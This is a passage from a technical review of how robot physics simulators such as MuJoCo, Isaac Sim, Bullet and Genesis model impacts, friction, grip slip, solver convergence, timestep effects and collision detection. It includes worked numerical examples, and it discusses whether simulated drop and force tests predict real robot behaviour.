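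Huang, Luo and colleagues (2026) came closest to a new replication in *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator*. They pushed one 3D-printed cube into another on a table and tracked both with four cameras. They fitted MuJoCo's friction, stiffness and damping settings to three collisions and tested the result on 14 others. Fitting cut the average error by about a third, from 1.14 to 0.73, on a scale that adds a weighted position error to an error in angle. Huang and colleagues conclude that MuJoCo's contact model doesn't fully capture real contact. Brax, another engine, did worse than MuJoCo after the same kind of fitting.

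This is weak evidence about engines in general because it comes from 14 test collisions between two cubes. The cameras also recorded only 60 frames per second, or one every 17 milliseconds. Even the softest landing in the mug example would begin and end within about one frame.

### Why one friction value does not fit every impact

An older experiment helps explain why physics engines reproduce bouncing badly. For *Learning Data-Efficient Rigid-Body Contact Models* (2017), Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues built an arena from two sheets of glass that confined a flat object to a vertical plane. A robot with a magnetic latch released the object from a new starting state each time, and cameras tracked it at 250 frames per second. The team recorded 2,000 drops and kept 1,718 after removing those with missing frames, reflections or other faults.

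They didn't test complete engines. They tested six formulas for a single impact, all of which treat the object as rigid and the contact as one instantaneous push at one point. Such a formula predicts the impulse P, and the velocity after the impact follows from

v_after = v_before + M⁻¹·Jᵀ·P,

where M contains the object's mass and resistance to rotation, and J relates its motion to that of the contact point. Two conditions limit P before any formula comes in. The object can't move into the floor, and it can't gain energy. On a graph of sideways against upward impulse, the impulses that meet both conditions fill part of an ellipse. Each of the six formulas picks one point in it, using a friction coefficient and a restitution coefficient.

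Fazeli and colleagues fitted the friction and restitution coefficients to the measured impulses. Depending on the model, the best friction coefficient ranged from 0.062 to 0.120 and the best restitution coefficient from 0.48 to 0.56. As with the acrylic cube, the fitted friction coefficient for the same surfaces differed by about a factor of two between models.

Fazeli and colleagues also looked for the best pair of coefficients for each drop separately. The best pair varied a great deal from drop to drop, and for a significant number of impacts no pair reproduced the measured impulse. For example, backspin, in which the contact point reverses its sliding direction during the impact, occurred in the experiments, but none of the six formulas can predict it. Fazeli and colleagues conclude that the coefficients should depend on how the object lands. Simulators rarely allow this. An engine with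 a single restitution value for a mug and a shelf uses that value whether the mug lands on its base or its handle.

The experiment also tested the assumption that objects touch at a single point. For every drop, Fazeli and colleagues used the measured outcome to calculate the best prediction that any rigid point-contact formula could have made. A model they trained on about 300 drops was more accurate than this, because it could also predict a twisting impulse. A twist at the contact means the force acts over an area, so even a hard object deforms enough to affect how it bounces. Engines that compute pressure over contact patches could in principle represent this twist, but the experiment didn't test whether they do so correctly.

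The team inferred each impulse from the object's velocity before and after the impact, so these results don't show how the force changed over time. With 4 milliseconds between frames, the cameras would miss the rise and fall of the force in a hard landing.

Some engines do not simulate the rise and fall of force during an impact. *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024) compares real robot impacts with AGX Dynamics, an industrial engine that resolves each impact in a single time step without any contact stiffness or damping. The paper validates the sudden change in velocity, using friction measured with a dynamometer and restitution set to zero. As with hard contact in PhysX, any force calculated from such an impact depends on the length of the time step.

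### Simulated force against measured force

Few studies have compared simulated contact forces with sensor readings. Of these, *Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an impact. In its experiment, the left index finger of a robot hand tapped three times on a flat surface fitted with a force sensor. A MuJoCo simulation used the same commands, starting finger position, controller gains and effort limit. The root mean square difference between the two force traces was 5.287 newtons.

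That is a large error for a task in which a finger must press firmly without doing damage. When the same robot lifted cardboard boxes, Cha and colleagues set a target force of 6 newtons for each finger. Without this force control, the robot put all ten boxes on the shelf but damaged three of them.

The test covers only one finger, one sequence of three taps and one engine, as Cha and colleagues acknowledge. Contact stiffness isn't among the settings they list as matched, and they name the contact model, the give in the real hardware and the response of the motors as possible causes of the error. Root mean square error also combines differences in strength and timing, so two force traces with equal peaks can produce a large error if one is slightly late. The force sensor took 90 readings per second, or one every 11 milliseconds, so it could have missed a short peak. The result shows that a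 simulated force can be badly wrong even when the commands match, but not how wrong MuJoCo usually is or whether its forces are usually too high or too low.

Fitting a stiffness to real measurements might not remove the error in simulated forces. Cha and colleagues modelled each real finger as a single spring and fitted its stiffness to about 5,000 force measurements. For the left index finger, the fitted model still had a root-mean-square error of 3.2 newtons, partly because it assumes contact at the centre of the fingertip, while the real contact moved around.

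The other comparisons from 2026 concern slow contact, where the results look better. *ContactBench 1.0* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that pressed door handles at 10 mm per second, about 300 times slower than the mug's landing speed. The team built the same handles in Newton with MuJoCo Warp and adjusted the stiffness and initial tension of a simulated spring in each hinge. The simulated forces then followed the shape of the measured curves and kept the three handles in the right order. Most of the resistance comes from the hinge spring, so the agreement supports the model of the handle more than the engine's contact law.

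*A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) applies a similar approach to robots touching people. The researchers pressed a robot arm into the forearm and abdomen of a soft medical manikin and adjusted the simulation until its force-indentation curves matched the measured ones. They excluded the arm's withdrawal because they hadn't measured how the surface recovers. They reused the forearm's parameters for the upper arm without measuring it separately, and they caution that a manikin may not yield like human tissue.

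*ViTacLab* (2026) reports an error of 0.53 newtons in the sideways force on simulated touch sensors, measured against a real sensor sliding over a surface. A simpler model that calculates force only from the depth of overlap was off by 1.85 newtons. The error of 0.42 newtons for the pressing force is weaker evidence of accuracy, because it was measured against Hertz's formula for elastic contact instead of a real sensor.

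A developer can check a simulated grip force without a force sensor, because a gripper holding an object motionless must exert an upward force equal to the object's weight. *GS-Playground* (2026) applies this test to MuJoCo with two of its integrators. Both kept the object in the grip, but with the Euler integrator the support force oscillated wildly, and its average error was more than 40,000 times as large as with the other integrator.

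Passing that test shows only that the forces balance at rest. Confirming the peak force of an impact requires a sensor fast enough to record it. For the mug's 1.7-millisecond landing, a sensor would have to take about 6,000 readings per second to get ten during the contact. New benchmarks don't necessarily include such measurements. *HolidayFactory 1.0*, a set of simulated industrial tasks from 2026, has detailed models of contacts, motors and sensors, and proposes impact impulse and peak pressure as measures of how gently a robot works. It does not yet compare any of its results with a physical robot.

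## Friction, slip and dropped objects

A robot drops an object when friction at its fingers can't carry the weight. For a 0.5 kg object between two fingers, the formula from the mug example, N = mg/(2μ), gives:

| μ | Force needed per finger |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 24.5 N |
| 0.18 | 13.6 N |
| 0.22 | 11.1 N |
| 0.36 | 6.8 N |

These are the coefficients from the cube tosses of Acosta and colleagues: 0.18 is the measured one, and the others are fitted.

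A gripper that presses with 12 newtons per finger can hold the object only if μ is at least 0.204. The object falls with the measured value of 0.18 but stays with the fitted value of 0.22, so an error of 0.04 in μ is enough to make the simulated grasp succeed every time the real robot would drop the object. If the arm accelerates upward at a, the required force per finger rises to m(g + a)/(2μ). At 3 metres per second squared and μ = 0.22, this is 14.6 newtons instead of 11.1, so an object that a stationary gripper holds securely may slip when the arm accelerates upward.

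A simulator might not use a friction coefficient even if it was measured correctly. When two objects touch, MuJoCo normally uses the larger of their friction coefficients. If a user gives a wet glass a μ of 0.1 and the rubber fingers a μ of 1, MuJoCo uses 1. The simulated fingers then need to press with only 2.5 newtons each to hold a 0.5 kg glass, a tenth of the correct force. To avoid this, the user can give the glass a higher priority, so that MuJoCo uses only the glass's coefficients, or set the friction for that pair of objects directly.

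### Pyramids instead of cones

At a given pressing force f_N, the friction cone permits any sideways force within a circle of radius μ·f_N. A four-sided pyramid replaces this circle with a square.

If the square fits inside the circle, friction is correct toward the corners but 29% too weak (1/√2 of the correct value) toward the middle of each side. If the square encloses the circle, friction is correct toward the middle of each side but 41% too strong (√2 times the correct value) toward the corners.

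MuJoCo's default pyramid is the smaller kind, since every force it permits also lies inside the round cone. Le Lidec and colleagues describe the larger kind, which limits each of the two sideways directions to μ·f_N separately. For the 0.5 kg object with μ = 0.22, the correct force per finger is 11.1 newtons. The smaller pyramid may require up to 15.8 newtons and the larger one as little as 7.9, depending on how the engine orients the contact's sideways axes relative to gravity.

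A pyramid also gives friction the wrong direction. Suppose a mug slides across a table at 1 metre per second, with μ = 0.3, at an angle of 20 degrees to one of the contact's axes. On a real surface with uniform friction, the mug would slide straight and stop after 17 cm. With the larger pyramid, friction slows the motion along both axes at the same rate, so the smaller velocity component reaches zero first and the path bends toward the other axis. The mug stops about 4 cm from the correct place, which could matter near the edge of a shelf.

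Adding sides to the pyramid reduces the error but makes the calculation slower. With eight sides, the friction is at most about 8% too weak or too strong. Genesis' *Rigid Collision Resolution*, part of the documentation for a newer engine that also uses a pyramid, describes this trade-off and calls the directional error slight. An error of 29% is much larger than the one that determined whether the gripper above dropped its object, though it may be slight for a robot walking on a rough floor.

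MuJoCo also offers round friction cones, called elliptic because friction may differ between the two sideways directions. Its developers recommend trying them because they are closer to physical reality, though they can slow the simulation.

### Creep in a firm grip

An object in a firm grip should not slide, but in many simulations it sinks slowly through the fingers. One cause is smoothed friction. Some engines make friction grow in proportion to sliding speed until it reaches the limit μ·f_N. Friction is therefore zero when the object is still, and the object must keep sliding for friction to support its weight. If friction reaches its limit at 2 mm per second and the object needs half of that limit, it slides at 1 mm per second. In 30 seconds it sinks 3 cm, which is enough to lose contact with a fingertip 2 cm high.

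In MuJoCo, creep comes from the softness that the engine adds to every contact. For an object hanging from a single contact with a round friction cone, the downward acceleration is

a = (1 − d)·g − d·b·v,

where d is the impedance, b the damping and v the sliding speed. The speed settles where a = 0:

v = (1 − d)·g/(d·b).

With d = 0.9 and b = 100 per second, which is close to MuJoCo's defaults, the object creeps at about 11 mm per second. If ten equal contacts share the load, the speed drops to about 1 mm per second.

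Neither the pressing force nor μ appears in this formula, so squeezing harder or making the surfaces rougher hardly changes the creep, as long as the grip is strong enough to keep friction inside its cone. This helps a developer tell creep from a real slip, which a tighter grip would stop. Creep matters more in longer tasks. An object that creeps at 1 mm per second moves only 3 mm in a three-second pick, but the same grip could fail on a long trip across a room.

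MuJoCo's documentation describes this slow slip as part of the design. For a firm grip, it recommends round friction cones, the Newton solver with a very small error tolerance, and a high impratio, which is the ratio of frictional to normal impedance. Raising impratio makes friction harder without making the surfaces harder, but high values work well only with round cones. Together, the recommended settings reduce the slip but don't eliminate it.

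If the object still slides, the user can turn on the no-slip solver. After the main calculation, it makes extra passes that recalculate only the friction forces and ignore the added softness. One to three passes are usually enough to stop the creep. The developers call this mechanism ad hoc because the final forces no longer solve any well-defined problem. They have also seen it make some simulations with many interacting contacts unstable. With the solver on, the simulator can no longer calculate forces from motion.

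These remedies don't help if the object slips quickly. The documentation then advises checking whether the gripper presses hard enough, whether μ is too low and whether the fingers touch the object at enough points. Vibration can also loosen a grip, and it often occurs because the robot's controller reacts too strongly to small errors. A shorter timestep may stop the vibration. Some of these faults would make a real gripper drop the object too, so the developer shouldn't automatically remove them from the simulation.

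### Points, patches and tilting plates

When a robot holds a plate by its rim, gravity pulls the plate down and also tends to rotate it about the line between the fingers. As with the mug, a contact patch resists this rotation, unlike a single point, because friction away from the patch's centre produces a torque. Engineers call this torsional friction.

Suppose the plate weighs 0.3 kg, and two square finger pads, each 2 cm wide, press on it with 20 newtons and μ = 0.5. Friction could support 20 newtons in total, and the plate weighs only about 3, so it won't fall out. Whether it rotates depends on how the fingers touch it:

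| Contact at each finger | Greatest torque both fingers can resist |
|---|---|
| One point | 0 |
| Whole pad, with even pressure | 0.15 N·m |
| Four points at the corners of the pad | 0.28 N·m |

If the fingers hold the plate 4 cm from its centre of mass, gravity exerts a torque of about 0.12 newton-metres. Real pads would keep the plate level, but in a simulation with one contact point per finger it swings down. At 8 cm the torque is about 0.24 newton-metres, enough to make the real plate swing down. A simulation with contacts at the corners keeps it level, because all the friction acts as far from the centre of the contact area as possible. A simulated robot can therefore spill food that a real one would carry safely, or the reverse.

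If the plate and fingers are convex shapes, MuJoCo's April 2026 switch to several contact points could by itself turn the first kind of error into the second.

Users can also add torsional friction to a single contact point. In MuJoCo, the torsional friction coefficient is a length, and multiplying it by the pressing force gives the maximum torque the contact can resist. According to the documentation, this length can be thought of as the diameter of the contact patch. For the pads in the example, the correct value would be about 4 mm, so entering the full width of 20 mm would overstate the resistance about fivefold.

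*Making the grasp honest* (2026), a set of notes on a MuJoCo model of the low-cost SO-101 robot arm, describes how such a setting can be overridden unnoticed. The developers had given a toy boat a torsional friction coefficient of 50 mm, but MuJoCo used the gripper's value of 5 mm because the gripper had a higher priority, and the boat turned by 6.9 degrees in the jaws. The notes recommend setting the friction for the jaws and the boat as a pair. However, without measuring how far a real boat turns, we can't tell whether a steadier simulated grip is more accurate.

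### How real friction varies

Even a simulator that followed Coulomb's law exactly would only approximate real friction, which can also depend on factors such as pressure, sliding speed, distance already slid, vibration and how long the surfaces have rested against each other (Jiang, Sun and Liu, 2018, *Data-Augmented Contact Model for Rigid Body Simulation*). Researchers have proposed many replacements for Coulomb's law, but none is more accurate in every situation.

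To study real friction, researchers often push flat objects across a surface. The objects both slide and turn, so researchers describe friction with a limit surface, the boundary of all the combinations of force and torque that friction can exert on the object. Yu, Bauza, Fazeli and Rodriguez recorded a dataset of such pushes at MIT. Jiang and colleagues mention a model by Zhou and colleagues that learns an object's limit surface from a small amount of data, and one by Bauza and Rodriguez that predicts the probabilities of different motions instead of a single motion, to account for random variation in friction.

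Random variation in friction matters most when a grip is only just strong enough. Suppose the real friction coefficient averages 0.18 but varies from one grasp to the next with a standard deviation of 10%. A gripper that presses on the 0.5 kg object with 15 newtons per finger needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.164 to hold it. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the real robot drops the object in about 18% of attempts, while a simulated robot that always uses the average never drops it. Testing over a range of friction values would reveal these drops, but only if the range matches the real variation.

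Jiang and colleagues needed examples of objects bouncing, sliding and spinning in all directions, but the MIT pushing dataset doesn't contain them, so they trained their model on simulated collisions. It matched that simulator better than a purely statistical model did, but this doesn't show that its friction is close to that of real materials.

### Whether simulated drops predict real ones

A direct test has a real robot and a simulated one attempt the same grasps, then compares which objects each dropped. *Making the grasp honest* summarizes such a test, which used 2,000 physical grasps to check the predictions of IPC-GraspSim, a simulator that models soft gripper jaws and prevents them from overlapping the object. IPC-GraspSim achieved an F1 score of 0.85 and did better than simple formulas and Isaac Gym, an earlier NVIDIA simulator based on PhysX. F1 combines the share of predicted successes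 that were correct with the share of real successes that the simulator predicted. If both shares were 0.85, 15 of every 100 grasps predicted to succeed would fail on the real robot.

The same notes report a test in which friction seemed to matter much less. SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real robot tasks, ranks policies by how well they perform. Varying the objects' friction sixteenfold left the ranking about equally close to the real one, while errors in the simulated motor controllers had a much larger effect. But a ranking can be correct even if every drop rate is wrong. If low friction made every policy drop an extra 20% of its objects, the best policy would still come first. The result therefore supports using an approximate μ to choose between policies, but not to estimate how often a robot will drop a glass. SIMPLER's tasks also didn't test whether objects rotate in the grip.

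Raising μ doesn't always make a simulated grip hold. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Stable grasping in Isaac Sim*, a user of version 5.1 reports that an object slipped whenever the gripper moved a bit faster, even with a friction coefficient of 10, although the real gripper held it firmly. By the formula for two fingers, with a μ of 10 each finger needs to press with only about 0.25 N to hold a 0.5 kg object at rest. If the simulated fingers were pressing with any steady force, low friction is an unlikely cause, and the problem was probably in the contact geometry, the gripper's control or the solver. This is one user's account and includes no force measurements.

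Some developers avoid the problem by making slips impossible. Ayoobi (2021) gave up on realistic grasping in Gazebo, a robot simulation platform, and recommended attaching the object to the fingertips with a fixed joint once the fingers have closed far enough. This is reasonable for testing whether the arm can move around obstacles, but it provides no evidence about dropped objects, because the joint holds a wet glass as securely as a dry one.

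An adhesion feature that MuJoCo introduced in July 2026 could have a similar effect. It lets contacts stick, which raises the friction limit from μ·f_N to μ·(f_N + adhesion). It is meant for sticky materials and magnets, but developers can also use it to steady a grip. With μ = 0.22 and 10 newtons of adhesion at each finger, each finger needs to press with only a little over 1 newton, instead of 11.1, to hold the 0.5 kg object. Unless the real fingers are sticky, the simulation will then miss most drops caused by a weak grip.

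### Handles that a robot can hook

Friction matters less if an object's shape helps hold it. When a drawer is stiff, people often hook a finger behind the handle instead of pinching it. Many simulators make this impossible because they build collision shapes from a few convex pieces, which have no holes or hollows. A drawer handle that looks like an open loop can therefore behave like a solid block.

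Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Real-IKEA*, tried to remove this error. They modelled 83 real IKEA handles and knobs and combined them with cabinets to make 1,079 simulated pieces of furniture for MuJoCo. They built each collision shape from hundreds of pieces instead of a few, so the openings stayed open. They checked the shapes by measuring how far points on the collision surface lay from the visible surface. They also gave the drawers three levels of resistance.

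In the first experiment, people and automatic methods controlled a simulated two-finger gripper to open drawers. A scripted pinch-and-pull opened every drawer at the lowest resistance and none at the highest. GraspGen, a neural network that proposes grasps, opened 11% of the drawers with loop-shaped handles and none of the others. People opened every drawer with a loop-shaped handle by putting a finger through the loop, but only 38% of those with knobs and 35% of those with a narrow lip for the fingertips.

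Xu and colleagues then trained a policy by trial and error, giving it the exact positions of the handle and the drawer. With the accurate handles, it learned to put a finger through the loop before pulling. They report that a policy trained on simplified handles learned to pinch and pull instead. They tested many saved versions of the policy, and the best one opened the drawers almost every time at all three levels of resistance. Because they chose it using these same tests, its success rate is probably somewhat too high.

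The experiment shows that collision shapes can determine which strategies a policy discovers, because a policy can't learn to use a hole that the simulator has filled in. It doesn't establish the paper's broader claim that robust manipulation requires physical accuracy. All the tests were in simulation, and Xu and colleagues give no success rate for the policy trained on simplified handles. They also didn't test accurate shapes and realistic resistance separately.

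Two fingers that pinch a smooth handle slip off once the pull exceeds 2·μ·N, which limits the load on the drawer. A finger hooked behind the handle can keep pulling until the robot's motors reach their limit or something breaks.

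## Effects of timestep, solver iterations and contact parameters

Suppose a robot fails a safety test if it drops a mug hard enough to break it, and the mug breaks at 1,000 newtons. A 0.3 kg mug that falls half a metre lands with a momentum of 0.94 newton-seconds. If a hard contact stops it within one physics step, the average force over that step is the momentum divided by the step length. The force is 235 newtons with a 4 millisecond step, 470 with 2 milliseconds and 940 with 1 millisecond, so the robot passes at all three. With a half-millisecond step, the force is 1,880 newtons and the robot fails for the same drop.

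As the step gets shorter, the computed force keeps growing without limit instead of approaching a correct value. The impulse is 0.94 newton-seconds at every step length. Results from an engine with hard contacts can therefore support a limit on impulse, but not on peak force.

With a compliant contact, the force does settle as the timestep shrinks. The last column below is for the softest landing in the earlier mug example, with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre and no damping. The calculation updates the velocity before the position and assumes that the mug touches the table exactly at the start of a step.

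| Physics step | Hard contact, average force | Compliant contact, peak force |
|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 235 N | 184 N |
| 2 ms | 470 N | 173 N |
| 1 ms | 940 N | 172 N |
| 0.5 ms | 1,880 N | 172 N |

The exact peak for this spring is 171 newtons. Even the 4-millisecond step comes close because the contact lasts 17 milliseconds. If the tabletop is a hundred times stiffer, the contact lasts 1.7 milliseconds, and the same accuracy requires steps a tenth as long. With a 4-millisecond step, the mug would move 12.5 mm into this stiffer table before the calculation produced any force. The force would be about 12,500 newtons, seven times the correct peak for that table.

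Some safety tests use much longer steps. *ROBOGATE* (2026), which searches for failures in robot policies before they are deployed, runs its physics in Isaac Sim at 60 steps per second, or one every 16.7 milliseconds. If an engine stopped the mug within one step, the average force would be 56 newtons. This step may be short enough for judging whether a robot picks up an object, but it is too long to resolve a hard landing.

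### What a solver leaves unsolved

When a Gauss-Seidel solver stops before it converges, objects sink into each other, as in Bullet, and the reported forces don't balance the objects' weights and the motor forces.

The number of passes the solver needs depends on the masses. In the earlier example of a box on a crate, each pass multiplies the error by M/(M + m), where M is the box's mass and m is the crate's. Getting the error below 1% takes 7 passes if the masses are equal, 49 if the box is ten times as heavy as the crate, and 463 if it is a hundred times as heavy.

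The solver converges slowly on tall stacks even if all the boxes weigh the same. The bottom contact has to carry the weight of the top box, but each pass carries the effect of that weight only one contact further down. In a stack of n equal boxes, each pass eventually multiplies the error by about cos²(π/2n). The solver needs roughly 45 passes to get within 1% for five boxes, and roughly 180 for ten.

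In a tight grasp, correcting the force at one finger pushes the object into the other finger, whose force then needs correcting. If each finger has an effective mass M and the object has a mass m, each solver pass leaves (M/(M + m))² of the error. For a 50-gram egg between two fingers with an effective mass of 1 kg each, the computed squeeze is only about 60% of what the motors apply after 10 passes, and about 98% after 40. With 10 passes, the simulated egg could slip out of a grip that would hold a real one, or survive a grip that would crush a real one.

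These figures assume the solver starts from zero. Reusing the previous step's forces helps less at impact, because those forces were either zero or very different from the new ones.

Le Lidec and colleagues tested solvers on a 1,000 kg cube stacked on a one-gram cube, allowing up to 10,000 passes. The formula for two boxes predicts that 99% of the error would remain after that many passes. No solver that treats contacts one at a time solved the problem, but solvers that handle all contacts together did. When simulated legged robots were pushed while standing, Gauss-Seidel quickly reached moderate accuracy, but in the harder cases it stopped improving before it reached high accuracy.

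In a test of whether such errors matter for a task, a controller walked a simulated four-legged robot, Solo-12, at a target speed. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the robot's speed hardly depended on the contact model or solver. On ground with bumps of about 10 cm and a friction coefficient of 0.3, the speeds under different models and solvers soon diverged. The feet slid more often there, and the simplified contact laws are wrong during sliding. Gauss-Seidel also sometimes reached its iteration limit before converging. A developer who compares two engines only on a flat, high-friction floor could therefore wrongly conclude that the choice doesn't matter on slippery, uneven ground such as a wet staircase.

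Le Lidec and colleagues wrote their own versions of all the solvers, so these results apply to the methods, not the released engines. They also had no real robot for checking which speed was right.

### How long a step each engine tolerates

An engine's results should converge as the timestep gets shorter. Erez, Tassa and Todorov (2015), in *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, used this convergence to compare Bullet, Havok (a game engine), MuJoCo, ODE (an older open-source engine) and PhysX. For each engine, they computed a reference motion with steps of 1/64 of a millisecond. They restarted the simulation from points along this motion with longer steps, up to 32 milliseconds, and measured how far the bodies strayed from the reference. They kept these trials short because once a body has strayed, even an accurate simulation may carry it further from the reference.

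MuJoCo was the most consistent engine overall, usually by orders of magnitude, and PhysX and Havok were the least. The most informative test for robot safety used a simulated arm and hand with 35 joints, which gripped a capsule and swung it around. The capsule stayed in the hand with timesteps of up to 16 milliseconds in MuJoCo, 2 in PhysX, 1/4 in ODE and 1/32 in Bullet. Havok wasn't part of this test. With a timestep of 4 milliseconds, the hand would have dropped the capsule in every engine tested except MuJoCo, but it kept hold in all four when the timestep was short enough, so the drops came from the timestep and not from friction or grip strength.

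Erez and colleagues develop MuJoCo, as they point out. The engines have also changed a great deal since 2015, so the ranking is a poor guide to current versions. The test measures only an engine's consistency with itself, so an engine with the wrong friction law can score perfectly and still be wrong about which objects are dropped.

Le Lidec and colleagues ran a similar test in which a growing force drags a cube across a plane. The convex contact model, the kind that MuJoCo and SAP use, depended most on the step length, because longer steps make the cube glide higher.

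### Tuning the parameters

Many settings that look numerical also affect how well a simulation matches reality. In *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning* (2020), Collins, Brown and colleagues used recordings of a real Kinova arm moving freely or pushing cubes, cylinders and cones. They ran 1,100 automatic searches for the parameters that best reproduced these recordings, in three versions of Bullet, in ODE and in the older engine called Newton. Their error score combined how far the simulated wrist and the objects' final positions were from the real ones.

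Tuning lowered the best error on each task by between 14% and 91%. It could also reverse the ranking of the engines. With its default settings, PyBullet's errors on two tasks with rolling objects were roughly a thousand times those of the other engines, perhaps because the object left the scene. After tuning, PyBullet was the most accurate engine on both tasks.

The searches most consistently found similar values for the timestep, object friction and maximum joint speed. The best timesteps were mostly close to each simulator's default, and Collins and colleagues recommend keeping the default. This advice applies only to motion because their score did not include forces. A timestep that puts the cube in the right place may still produce the wrong impact force.

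Tuning more parameters didn't reliably improve the match. When the searches adjusted 57 parameters instead of 31, the best result was worse on five of the 11 tests (the ten tasks and a combination of all ten) and better on three. The larger set included all 31, so in the five worse cases the search missed a solution at least as good as the earlier one. A poor match after tuning can therefore result from a failed search rather than a limit of the engine.

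### Moving a policy to another engine

A policy can also come to depend on the simulator it was trained in. In *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) trained policies in one engine and tested them on the same task in another, with 100 random seeds for each combination. One task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a maximum score of 200. Policies trained in MuJoCo with TD3, a common learning method, scored 199 there and 112 in Bullet. Policies trained in Bullet scored 182 there and 2.4 in MuJoCo.

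Contact can't explain this difference, because balancing a pole doesn't depend on contact. The two versions of a task may differ in other ways. For example, in the Bullet version of a four-legged walking task, most of the values the policy receives are dummies. The experiment therefore shows that a high score in one simulator may not carry over to another, but it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the physics. To test the physics alone, a developer first has to match the robot model, sensor values, motor limits and control rate.

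### When tiny differences decide the outcome

A 10 cm cube balanced on one edge falls onto one face if it leans slightly to the left and onto another if it leans slightly to the right. Near the balance point, the lean grows about tenfold every 0.23 seconds, so two cubes that start a hundredth of a degree to either side of balance will lean ten degrees in opposite directions after about three quarters of a second. A tumbling object that lands on an edge or corner can amplify a difference in the same way, and a second bounce can amplify it again.

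Rounding alone can make repeated runs of the same simulation differ. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. In the single precision common on GPUs, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. A GPU may add contact forces in a different order each time. According to *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025), a fixed random seed therefore doesn't guarantee identical results in Isaac Gym.

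*GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan et al., 2026) measured how large these differences become. A steel ball rolled down a ramp into a stack of 27 small wooden cubes, in 16 real trials and in seven GPU simulators. Each simulator ran 16 scenes in parallel from identical starts with fixed seeds, and the researchers repeated the whole run ten times. They compared the arrangements of cubes after five seconds by the average distance a cube would have to move to turn one arrangement into the other.

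| Simulator | Between scenes in one run | Between whole runs | From the real cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill | 4.8 cm | 0 | 2.5 cm |
| MuJoCo Playground | 0 | 1.4 cm | 3.4 cm |
| MJX | 0 | 0 | 4.0 cm |
| MuJoCo Warp | 4.6 cm | 2.2 cm | 4.2 cm |
| Genesis | 0 | 0 | 4.8 cm |
| Isaac Lab | 4.2 cm | 0 | 5.4 cm |
| Madrona | 32.5 cm | 11.5 cm | 211.6 cm |

In Isaac Lab, identical starts led to arrangements 4.2 cm apart. A second run gave the same set of arrangements, so running the test twice would not reveal the variation. Genesis and MJX showed no such variation, but this doesn't make them more accurate, and 16 identical scenes provide no more information than one. Madrona's error was large because friction failed to stop the cubes. These figures come from one scene and one graphics card, and Zhang and colleagues caution that other hardware or versions may behave differently.

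Averages over many episodes can still be stable. *RoboDojo* (2026), a manipulation benchmark in Isaac Sim, reports consistent success rates for three policies across three graphics cards, with three seeds on each. Rounding may send some cubes left instead of right, but it probably sends about as many right instead of left. A friction coefficient that is too high shifts the average because its errors don't cancel out in this way.

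Averaging an object's possible motions can produce a motion that matches none of them. If a cube balanced on its edge could fall either way, the average of the two falls is a cube that stays balanced. In Zhang, Xu and Pan (2026), *PhysLDM*, neural networks trained to predict a single path for a tumbling soft object tended to produce a damped average of the possible paths.

Engines also differ in how smoothly the outcome changes with the initial conditions. *Predictable behavior during contact simulation* (Chung and Pollard, 2016) compared this in Bullet, DART, MuJoCo and ODE, and ODE and DART were the most predictable, according to Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro. Predictability makes it easier to train a policy, but it doesn't necessarily make a simulation more faithful, because some real contacts, such as a mug landing on its rim, are unpredictable too.

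### Testing whether a verdict depends on the settings

A developer can measure these effects by rerunning the same episodes with one change at a time:

1. Repeat the test without changing anything, or with changes of a micrometre in the starting positions. The verdicts that change show the effect of rounding.
2. Halve the physics step, but keep the rate at which the policy sends commands. If the verdict depends on a force, keep halving until the force settles. With hard contact it won't, and the test needs a compliant contact or a limit on impulse.
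3. Go back to the original step and double the solver iterations. If the grip forces change noticeably, the original number was too low. (In some cloth models, extra iterations also make the cloth stiffer.)
4. Vary stiffness and friction over the range that measurements leave open, first separately and then together.

For each change in settings, the report should give the number of episodes that went from pass to fail and the number that went from fail to pass. If ten go each way, the overall pass rate stays the same even though 20 verdicts have changed. These counts should be compared with the changes from the first step, where only rounding differs. If rounding alone changes 6 of 200 verdicts, 7 changes after halving the timestep are no cause for concern, but 40 are.

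For the falling mug, the fourth step matters most. If the developer estimates the contact stiffness at 200,000 newtons per metre, the peak force is about 770 newtons and the mug survives, but at stiffnesses above about 340,000 it breaks. Cube tosses can't show whether the real shelf's stiffness is above or below that threshold. If the plausible range runs from 100,000 to 1,000,000, the test can't determine whether the mug would break until someone measures the shelf.

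## False contacts that throw or hold objects

A physics engine's collision detection can wrongly report a deep overlap between two objects that have a gap between them. The solver then pushes them apart, so a can that a robot has just put in a basket may fly out.

### How an engine finds contacts

Comparing every surface in a scene with every other would take too long, so engines narrow the search in stages. Coumans (2010), who started the Bullet engine, describes a broad phase that puts a box around each object and keeps only the pairs whose boxes overlap. A mid phase repeats this for the parts of complicated objects, and a narrow phase computes contact points for the pairs that remain.

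These parts are usually convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points of a part stays inside it. *CuACD* (2026) explains that splitting a shape such as a mug into exactly convex pieces is a very hard computing problem and produces far more pieces than a simulator needs, so developers use an approximate split instead. Shapes built by hand from boxes and capsules can differ substantially from the visible object, according to *VisACD* (2026). Automatic methods can match the object more closely. For example, the method in *Approximate Convex Decomposition for 3D Meshes with Collision-Aware Concavity and Tree Search* (2022) preserves details such as kettle spouts and toaster slots with fewer pieces than earlier methods.

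Many engines use GJK, an algorithm named after Gilbert, Johnson and Keerthi, to measure the distance between two convex pieces. NVIDIA's *Gjk Queries* explains that GJK requires only a way to find the farthest point of a piece in any given direction. It picks such a point on each piece and subtracts one from the other. It forms a point, line segment, triangle or tetrahedron from one to four of these differences, then replaces corners until the shape is as close to the origin as possible. The shape's distance from the origin is the distance between the pieces.

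GJK measures the distance between pieces but not how far they overlap. To handle shallow contact, an engine can surround each piece with a thin margin. The contact depth is then the margin minus the distance between the pieces inside (Catto, 2007). If the inner pieces also overlap, the engine needs a slower algorithm.

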